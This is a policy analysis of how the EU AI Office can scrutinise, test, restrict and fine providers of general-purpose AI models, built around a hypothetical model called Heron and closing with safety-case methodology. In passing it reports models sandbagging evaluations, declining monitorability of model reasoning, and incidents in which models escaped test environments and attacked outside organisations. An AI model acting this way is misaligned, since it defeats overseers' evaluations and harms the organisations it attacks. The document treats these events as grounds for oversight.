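Outsiders could also alert the AI Office to a problem with the model itself. Companies that build products on a model can use the channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to complain that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. For example, a firm that sells laboratory software based on Heron might notice that Heron gives good advice on obtaining dangerous materials. The firm probably won't have seen the Model Report, so it could complain about Heron's behaviour but not about the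 developer's reasoning.

Such a firm may also be afraid to complain. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) warned that a provider could retaliate with worse access or higher prices. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but complainants must identify themselves to it. People who work with a provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

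Under Article 90, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for having systemic risk. According to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the members must agree, which means 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel would need evidence about what Heron can do, because a thin justification is not in itself a concrete risk.

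### Asking for information

If talks do not fill the gap in Heron's report, the Commission can send a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request can cover documents that the provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information needed to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

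The Commission might ask Heron's developer why it thinks the laboratory tasks predict real-world help, which tests covered the other stages of an attack, and why it stopped testing when it did. If the developer has a good analysis that it left out of the report, it can send it, which may resolve the problem. If it has none, its safest answer is to say so. The Commission could not fine the developer for that answer, because it would be complete and honest, but it would be strong evidence that the developer had not assessed the risk properly.

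The Commission may also have reason to formally request the Model Report under Article 91, even though the AI Office already has a copy. Article 101 allows fines for misleading information in the same clause as fines for ignoring a request, so a company could argue that the clause does not cover a report it sent under the voluntary Code. That argument fails if the company supplies the same report in response to a formal request.

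### Testing the model

The AI Office can also run its own tests after consulting the AI Board. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, it may do this to assess compliance when its information requests have not produced enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. It does not have to request information before testing for systemic risks.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), its source code, the computers that run it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. For Heron, this would presumably include a version without filters, so the testers could measure both what the model can do and how well the filters restrict it. Uuk had asked the Commission to guarantee access to versions with and without filters. The final text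 does not mention them, but it lets the Commission ask for whatever access suits the purpose of the evaluation.

The depth of access matters because a model may deliberately perform badly in a test. Uuk cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the tests where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could see which questions the testers asked and adjust its model.

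Independent experts may carry out the tests for the Commission. Before appointing them, the Commission must consider whether they share ownership, staff or resources with AI companies, and whether they have had contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests, which Uuk had found the draft did not require. The provider can submit reasons for doubting an expert's independence or competence, but it cannot veto the appointment.

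### Changing or withdrawing the model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request three kinds of measures where necessary and appropriate. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

| Measure | Express condition | Use against Heron's report |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54 | None | Very limited, because these articles mainly cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU |
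| Mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Stronger filters or identity checks |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None | Stop offering Heron to some or all customers |

The first row omits Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore has no express power under Article 93 to tell Heron's developer to redo its assessment or rewrite its justification. It can ask for safeguards, such as better filters, after an evaluation, or it can ask the developer to withdraw Heron. Withdrawal is the most drastic measure, yet it has fewer express conditions than a request for safeguards. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that withdrawal was necessary and appropriate if it had not tested the model.

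Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that promise binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement could make Heron safer without producing a good justification, because the commitments concern safeguards rather than reports.

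Article 94 gives providers further procedural rights, taken from the EU's general rules for checking products on the market. These rights apply where the AI Act has no more specific ones.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order "interim measures" before it opens a case that may lead to a fine. These include preventing a provider from making a model available on the market. The Commission needs to find an infringement at first sight and show urgency because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

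Uuk supported this power but wanted the text to confirm that it covers models already on sale and to let the Commission also use it after opening a case. The final regulation does neither. The second omission may matter little, since the regulation does not stop the Commission from requesting a withdrawal under Article 93 once a case is open.

The emergency power may also be open to legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. A company could argue that neither provision covers a power to ban a model, even temporarily. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner. Article 101 also does not expressly list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, so the Commission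 might have to fine the company for the underlying infringement instead.

### Fines

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act's relevant provisions, fails to supply proper information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies to all four grounds, although Christoph mentions a lower one for withholding information or access.

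Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet. If Heron's developer had a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be €6 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover.

The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can see the documents the findings rely on, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the whole file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the infringement to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

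A single fine may not persuade a rich company to stop selling a profitable model. Other EU laws on digital services let the Commission charge a company for each day that an infringement continues. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" but gives no grounds, procedure or maximum for them. Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the implementing regulation, which also mentions the payments without explaining how to impose them.

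### Is a poor justification illegal?

The first ground for a fine covers infringements of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. The Commission therefore cannot fine Heron's developer merely because its justification falls short of Measure 7.2. It has to connect the weak report to something the Act requires, and whether it can depends on why the report is weak.

| What the AI Office discovers | Likely position under the Act |
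|---|---|
| The developer assessed the risk well but explained it badly | Probably no infringement of Article 55, if the developer can produce the assessment |
| The developer never considered some stages of an attack | A good case under Article 55, because it left part of the risk unassessed |
| The developer described tests that it did not run | Misleading information, most clearly if the Commission had formally requested it |
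| The developer refuses to answer a formal request | A ground for a fine, however safe Heron is |

The second row is the most important for safety, and the developer would probably contest it. The developer could argue that it assessed and mitigated the risk by running tests, reporting the results and adding filters. The AI Office could reply that the tests covered only one stage of an attack, so they did not assess the whole risk. This argument is stronger than an objection to the 60% limit, because Article 55 sets no limit of its own.

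The developer's signature on the Code helps the AI Office in this dispute. If the developer has broken Measure 7.2, it can no longer rely on compliance with that part of the Code and will have to show in some other way that it assessed the risk properly. The signature also makes negligence harder to deny, because the developer had agreed in writing to provide a detailed justification.

On the Commission's reading, only companies that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, so the AI Office can question a Signatory's compliance with Article 55 without first overturning such a presumption. Some accounts give the Code more legal weight. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that regulators will presume that Signatories comply with the Act.

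Signing the Code may still reduce a fine, but the Commission's guidelines refer to commitments that a provider has carried out, so a commitment that Heron's developer broke is unlikely to reduce its fine much.

### How long could Heron stay on sale?

The table shows what happens to Heron's report if the developer cooperates as little as it can. The dates are invented, and only the last interval reflects a fixed minimum.

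| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2027 | The developer releases Heron and hands over the report | Measure 7.7 of the Code |
| 14 June | AI Office staff ask about the gap; the developer sends more details about its expert panel | Article 89 |
| 5 July | The Commission formally requests the missing analysis | Article 91 |
| 26 July | The developer answers that it never tested Heron's help with obtaining materials or using a weapon | Article 91 |
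| 6 September | After consulting the Board, the AI Office starts an evaluation | Article 92 |
| 15 November | The testers report that Heron greatly helps novices with both stages and that its filters are easy to get round | Article 92 |
| 29 November | In a structured dialogue, the developer offers only to add a warning for users | Article 93(2) |
| 13 December | The Commission requests that the developer withdraw Heron | Article 93(1)(c) |
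| 10 January 2028 | The Commission sends preliminary findings for a fine | Article 101(2) |
| 31 January | Earliest deadline for the developer's reply | Implementing regulation |

Heron would be on sale for more than six months before the Commission told the developer to withdraw it. The Commission could try to act on 26 July, either with an interim measure or by requesting a withdrawal without first evaluating the model. By then it would know that the developer had not assessed part of the risk, which might well count as an infringement at first sight. But it would not yet know whether Heron was dangerous, so it would have trouble showing a risk of serious damage.

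The burden of proof has therefore shifted from the developer to the Commission. Under the Code, the developer must show why the risk is acceptable. Once Heron is on sale, the Commission must give reasons for thinking that the risk is serious enough to justify stopping it. Between July and November, neither has done so, and customers can keep using Heron.

### A check before release, or only afterwards?

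During the drafting of the Code, providers feared that parts of it would become a system of pre-release approval. The AI Office can influence a release in advance. It learned about Heron on 25 January, more than four months before the launch, and received the Framework within weeks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty to assess and mitigate risk applies from the start of the large training run. The guidelines also encourage providers to cooperate closely with the AI Office during training. If AI Office staff said in March that the 60% limit looked too high, the developer would have good reason to address this before June, because it might otherwise face an evaluation, a fine or a withdrawal soon after the launch.

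The emergency power also supports this view, because "preventing" a company from making a model available suggests that the Commission can act before the release. On the broadest reading, the Commission could block a release if it foresaw a serious danger, even though companies don't ordinarily need its permission.

The opposite view starts from the scope of the Act. In its overview, the Future of Life Institute notes that the Act covers providers only if they place their model on the EU market. The complaints channel likewise covers only models already on that market. An interim measure requires an infringement, and it is hard to see what a company that has never released a model in the EU could have infringed if the duties do not yet bind it. The Model Report also arrives too late for a check before release.

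The second view fits the ordinary procedure better. The Commission can reply that at least some duties must apply before release, because the Act requires providers to notify it before training ends. But failing to notify the Commission is different from justifying a risk badly. The AI Office's ability to pressure a company before it releases its first model depends mostly on the company's wish to avoid trouble later.

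The AI Office is in a stronger legal position when a company changes a model that is already on the market. When Heron's developer plans to connect it to biology software in September, the Act already covers Heron, and the developer clearly has a duty to assess its risks. The Commission could object before customers get the connection, but only if it hears about the plan in time, and the updated report may not arrive until after the launch.

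## Can the AI Office tell a sound justification from a weak one?

The AI Office can act on a weak Model Report only if somebody there notices the weakness. The reviewer of a safety case needs the time and expertise to find flaws in the argument and the authority to reject it. By early December 2026, the Commission had formally questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers about safety, but it had not opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. It is too early to say how well the AI Office judges a justification, though its first questions offer some clues.

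How hard the job is depends on what is wrong with the report. The table gives five possible flaws in the report on Heron.

| Flaw | What would reveal it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does not explain why the laboratory tasks predict real-world help | Careful reading | AI Office staff |
| A software fault cut Heron off early in 10% of the test runs | Extra samples or full test logs | Staff who have run such tests themselves |
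| Heron's filters are easy to get round | New tests of the model | Evaluators working for the Commission |
| The 60% limit is too high | Studies with volunteers | Biologists, if such studies exist |
| Managers approved the release for reasons that the report leaves out | Internal records and conversations with staff | Evaluators inside the company, or a whistleblower |

Any careful reader can spot a missing explanation, but even the best experts could miss a limit that is too high, because the studies that would show it may not exist.

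### Staff and advisers

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and evaluation of models. The office can also draw on the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair. In November, the AI Office gave one of its advisory bodies an overview of new AI capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. Its staff evidently follow the field, but finding the flaw in one company's argument is harder.

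The Office's total headcount would overstate its capacity to review Model Reports, because its staff also work on innovation policy, a cybersecurity plan and other laws. The Commission does not give the number of people who can review the reports in its announcements about outside evaluators, but the number needed can be roughly estimated.

Suppose four specialists, one for each risk that every Signatory must consider, spend three weeks each on a report, for a total of 12 weeks of work. If 40 reports and major updates arrive in a year, the AI Office needs about 11 reviewers who each work 44 weeks a year to do the 480 weeks of work. If 200 arrive, it needs about 55 reviewers. Receiving 200 is plausible if hundreds of models pass the 10^25 threshold, as some estimates suggest.

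The AI Office can save time by skimming the reports on weaker models and concentrating on those for frontier models, but it still has to keep up with new releases. Anthropic published a system card for Opus 5.5 in September and another for Fable 5.2 in November, while the Commission was still gathering information about incidents from the summer. If the AI Office takes three months to fully assess one report, it may finish after the company has released its next model.

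Some outsiders doubt that the EU can check what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter from three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things like computing power and test results. The letter is a call for action and not an audit of the AI Office, but a reviewer would have to verify test results to find the software fault in the table.

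### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. In an interview published two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date.

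Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first, but she confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. Other developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore not have satisfied the AI Office.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that the requests had gone to dozens of companies. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, so the total is a poor measure of the AI Office's safety work. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

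Virkkunen described the safety questions in outline. The Commission wanted to know:

- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing their models;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after releasing it.

The questions Virkkunen described are sensible ones about evidence and safeguards, but none is about why a company considers its risks acceptable. The full requests may include such a question, since Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55.

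There is one sign that the AI Office has already found companies' documents insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. The summary does not identify the documents or what they lacked. The AI Office may have rejected an argument, or it may only have wanted more detail about the incidents.

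The Commission later asked both companies for more information. Uuk cites a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The question about changes to the risk assessment is a good test of a justification because the company has to explain either what was wrong with its old assessment or why the incidents did not warrant changing it.

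Both companies have replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January. Such proceedings would be much better evidence of the AI Office's judgment than its questions are, because the Commission would have to state what it thought the companies had done wrong before it could fine them.

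### Whose definitions?

Martino Lena argues that the AI Office could struggle even with plenty of skilled staff, because it enforces the rules against definitions that the companies chose themselves. Additional evaluators would still grade each model by its provider's standards. Some of the most important choices also look like technical details.

Martino Lena's clearest example comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when Astra refuses a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, the testers cannot tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which may overstate what the model can do but is less likely to miss a dangerous capability.

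Such a choice can have a large effect. Suppose Heron's test has 100 laboratory tasks, and Heron completes 35, fails 45 and refuses 20. Its developer could score the refusals in three obvious ways.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | With the 15-point margin | Below the 60% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 35% | 50% | Yes |
| Leave them out | 44% | 59% | Yes, barely |
| Count them as successes | 55% | 70% | No |

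The same test results could support a release or rule it out, depending on how the developer scores refusals. The developer has to describe its scoring in the Model Report, so the AI Office could work out that this choice decided the outcome. But no rule expressly requires the developer to point this out, and a reviewer might miss one sentence about scoring in a report of several hundred pages.

OpenAI also disclosed in the same system card that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, treating Astra's underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Better science could help measure this loss more accurately, but it could not by itself settle how much loss is acceptable. The AI Office seems to have noticed in this case, since the Commission's later questions covered models that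 are harder to monitor.

Martino Lena's last example is about corporate discretion. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to working with outside evaluators based inside the company. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that safety should not depend on good faith.

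Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy of the steps in a model's life at which companies must make value judgments. It might follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. At each step, the company would record what it decided and on what principle. The AI Office could build a first version from public documents, and the next revision of the Code could make the entries compulsory.

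Under this scheme, the treatment of refusals might have its own entry, where Heron's developer would have to write that it counted refusals as failures and explain why. If nine other companies counted them as successes, the AI Office would see at once that Heron's developer was the exception and could ask about it.

There is a good case for leaving companies discretion over the choices themselves, because they know their models better than a regulator does and may find a better method long before anyone can revise the Code. Discretion also reduces the risk of a shared mistake, since if every company had to use the same laboratory tasks and those tasks measured the wrong thing, every justification that relied on them would fail. Martino Lena largely agrees, and thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target because the technology moves so fast.

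A taxonomy could nevertheless reduce this variety. If the AI Office questions every company that differs from the rest, companies can most easily avoid questions by copying the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A company with an unusually cautious rule would stand out as much as one with a lax rule. Companies might also fill in the entries with stock phrases, as some already do when describing safety margins.

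These are reasons to use the taxonomy carefully, but they do not justify letting a company hide a choice that decided whether its model passed. An entry on refusals would let Heron's developer choose its own scoring rule while making that rule much easier to find. The AI Office would still have to judge whether the developer's reason for the rule was sound.

### Outside evaluators

The AI Office also depends on outsiders to test models, including testers hired by companies before a release and experts the Commission may appoint itself. It therefore needs to know whose results to trust. Suppose one outside team reports that Heron's filters are robust and another bypasses them in an afternoon. A reviewer would want to know which team had more experience, and whether either had a financial reason to please the developer.

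The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a system the AI Office is working on that would score evaluators on such points. Evaluators should know the subject they are testing, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office presented its proposal at an online workshop on 15 July to experts from 19 of the 20 organisations it had selected, all of which had experience of evaluating models. The experts were broadly positive, but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence.

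Some of those organisations may later be scored under criteria they helped to shape. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid while so few people know how to run the tests. The small number of evaluators also makes it harder for the Commission to appoint experts, because it must first consider their recent contracts with providers. An organisation that tests Heron for its developer in April may be a poor choice to test it for the Commission in September.

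A high score would also show only that an evaluator is competent and independent, not that the evaluator had enough time and access or had even looked at the developer's justification.

The AI Office's next project addresses the problem of access. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". In these evaluations, qualified outsiders assess a company's systemic risks over an extended period, with much the same access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents as employees have.

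An embedded evaluator could check whether the justification influenced the decision, which is very hard to see in a finished report. Someone who had talked to Heron's managers before the release would know whether they relied on the test score or on the filters. The evaluator could also examine models that a company uses only internally, for which the AI Office may never receive a report.

In the workshop's questions, the Commission asks how long embedded evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, and whether companies should tell them in advance about new training methods. It also asks who should grade the evaluators, and suggests that a regulator such as the AI Office could.

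What the evaluators may publish matters just as much. If Heron's developer refuses access to its incident records and the evaluator may not disclose the refusal, a favourable report could mislead its readers. The Commission raises the possibility of evaluators publishing what access they received and what the company refused. Evaluators might also state where a company had removed material and whether this affected the conclusions.

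Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job at the company. The workshop may therefore consider rotating individual evaluators and imposing "cooling-off periods". These measures would help little if the company could replace an evaluator it disliked.

Hungary has proposed the more direct solution of putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács has also called for an international agreement on developing AI safely, according to *Tanács Zoltán* (Bede, 2026). If the teams worked for the EU, they would not depend on the laboratory for their next contract, and they could tell the AI Office about a problem before it reached a Model Report. However, the EU would have to find enough specialists, and it would probably need the companies' cooperation because most leading laboratories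 are outside Europe.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's models escaped the closed environment where the company was assessing their hacking skills. The incident is a good test of the system because providers are supposed to update a Model Report when events undermine it.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office as well as to the public. But *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI told the AI Office at about the same time as everyone else, or if Benifei did not know about the notification. In both accounts, the EU learned of the break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal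 it or recognised a duty to do so.

Herbosch considers this incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The Act's exemption for research is one reason for doubt. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents like this one, which happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The same question applies to Anthropic's case, because its model also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

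The AI Office has other, less reliable ways to learn of an incident. Any person or company can use its new complaint tool, so a victim like Hugging Face could, but it would first have to find out that the intruder was an AI model and whose model it was. An employee of the model's developer could use the whistleblower tool if they had noticed the break-in and were willing to report it.

Whether OpenAI should have updated a Model Report after the incident depends on what it had argued in its existing reports. If it had argued that a released model would not attack outside systems, and a similar model then did, it would have had good reason to doubt that argument, and the Code would require an update. If it had argued only that its filters stop customers from using the model for hacking, the break-in would be less relevant, because no customer was involved.

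Other companies may also have had to act, because an incident involving a competitor's similar model can undermine a justification. Anthropic cited incidents of this kind when it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, so they have already changed one published conclusion about safety. Outsiders cannot check whether the AI Office also received updated Model Reports, but answers to the Commission's question about changes to risk assessments should show whether it did.

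The hardest case is the research model involved in the break-in, which OpenAI used only internally. Unless Pistillo's broad reading of the Act is right, OpenAI did not have to write a Model Report on it. The AI Office could ask afterwards what had gone wrong, but it may never have had a justification to check beforehand.

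## Would requiring explicit safety cases make the reports better?

The EU could require companies to write the argument in a Model Report as an explicit safety case. This would probably help reviewers find the weak steps. But other industries' experience shows that a company can spend years on a safety case that misses the main danger.

### What companies would have to add

For each systemic risk, a company would have to:

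- state a top claim, such as "the risk of Heron helping someone carry out a biological attack is acceptable";
- write out the reasoning that leads from the evidence to that claim;
- list the defeaters it knows about and answer each one, or explain why the remaining doubt is small;
- have somebody independent review the argument itself, as well as the model.

The report already contains most of the evidence, so the main new work would be on the reasoning. In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments of this kind into six elements. Hawkins (2025) writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that every notation for safety arguments still builds on Toulmin's work. The table applies the six elements to Heron.

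| Element | Meaning | Example from Heron's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion | The biological risk is acceptable |
| Data | The evidence | Heron scores 35%, or 50% with the safety margin |
| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | A model that scores below 60% gives novices little help with any stage of an attack |
| Backing | Evidence for the warrant | Volunteers assisted by a model that scored 55% did no better than volunteers with a search engine |
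| Rebuttal | Exceptions | The claim may fail if users connect Heron to biology software |
| Qualifier | How sure the developer is | Fairly sure about laboratory work, less sure about the other stages |

The short justification from earlier, which only compares Heron's score with the limit, has a claim and data but no warrant.

Hawkins also recommends separating the argument about risk from the reasons for trusting it. Everything in the risk argument must bear directly on how the harm could happen. Material on staff competence or process quality goes into a separate "confidence argument", attached to the step it supports. If Heron's developer wrote ten pages about its expert panel, it would have to attach them to a particular step, and a reviewer would soon notice if that step were missing.

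### What reviewers would gain

Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit argument to help developers and outsiders spot shortcomings in a risk assessment. An empty "warrant" row would expose a missing explanation that readers could easily overlook in a report of several hundred pages. A reviewer with only a few days could also start with the step where an error would do the most damage.

Explicit claims would also make updates easier to follow. The Code already requires a log of how and why a report has changed, but the developer doesn't have to connect each change to a part of its argument. The next table shows how a developer could make those connections, assuming that its argument relies on Heron's low ability and not on its filters.

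| Event after release | Claim that it affects | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| A new prompting method adds 18 points | Later improvements will add no more than 15 points | Choose a new margin, because Heron now scores 53% before any allowance for further gains |
| The developer connects Heron to biology software | The score of 35% is the best that Heron can do | Test Heron again with the software |
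| Volunteers assisted by a model that scores 50% complete the hardest steps | A model below 60% adds too little danger | Reconsider the limit and every report that relies on it |
| Users get round Heron's filters | None in the biological argument | Record why that argument still holds, and check the arguments for other risks |

It is less certain how much a structured argument helps reviewers. There is little evidence that safety cases work, and Buhl and colleagues add that the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Disasters are rare, so it is hard to count the ones a safety case prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that the question remains open for most of them.

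The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case is encouraging because the reviewers found specific weaknesses in the published reasoning. But to measure the benefit of the safety case structure, someone would have to compare their findings with those of reviewers who had the same information in an ordinary report.

The AI Office could run such a comparison by planting ten flaws in a report on an invented model, then giving 20 reviewers the ordinary version and 20 others a version with explicit claims. If the first group found four flaws on average and the second found six, the structure would have helped. Both versions would need to contain the same facts, or the second group might do better because it had more information. The AI Office should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who objected to everything would find all ten flaws.

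### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013), he attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe, and calls it "an accident waiting to happen".

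The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers.

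According to the inquiry's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. An AI developer could make a similar assumption if its earlier models had caused no catastrophe. That assumption would be less justified, because the developer's record would be much shorter and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

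People disagree about what the Nimrod accident implies for safety cases in general. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that the inquiry cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Hawkins, however, quotes a finding that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case "had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention".

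According to that finding, the fault lay with a bad safety case, and a good one would have saved the aircraft. But experienced organisations with an independent adviser spent four years on the safety case and still missed the key dangers, so an EU requirement to write safety cases will not ensure that AI companies write good ones.

The inquiry also found faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, these included excessive length, obscure language, a failure to concentrate on the major hazards, and routine outsourcing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. The AI Office could guard against some of these faults by, for example, limiting the main argument to 20 pages per risk and asking the people who assessed the model to write it.

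### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she stresses that regulators differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. According to Hawkins, Leveson criticises safety cases for confirmation bias, arguments written after the system is finished, and paperwork for its own sake.

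Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Suppose one study finds that Heron gives novices little help and another finds that it helps them a great deal. Employees whose task is to show that Heron is safe may examine the second study for errors and accept the first without checking it, even if they are acting in good faith.

Feakins and colleagues describe a related objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer only if the company starts the safety case early, rather than a week before release.

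Habli and colleagues reject the claim that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The bias may not be specific to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers reports knowing companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment to regulators that require safety cases and in civil aviation, which has its own certification process. The contributor saw no systematic bias in how assessors approached safety cases. This is one person's experience, but it fits the suspicion that any company will favour its own product, whether or not the regulator requires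 a safety case.

Hawkins proposes to counter the bias by making writers challenge the argument while they build it. In the example of an insulin pump, the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the writers treat this as an open question. They break the claim down into claims about three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Before they go into more detail, they must look for challenges, such as a hazard missing from the list. They repeat this at every level, and an independent reviewer examines the result.

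Some engineers go further and write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe. Heron's developer could give one team a month to argue that Heron would help an attacker, then require the team that wrote the safety case to answer. A counter-case accompanies the safety case, unlike a "risk case", which replaces it and sets out the dangers. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

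To meet Leveson's objection about timing, the EU would also have to ask for the argument earlier. Heron's developer could write a first version when it approves its Framework on 22 February, more than three months before release. Most of the evidence would be missing, but the developer would have to state what it expected the tests to show. That would make it harder to fit the argument to the results later.

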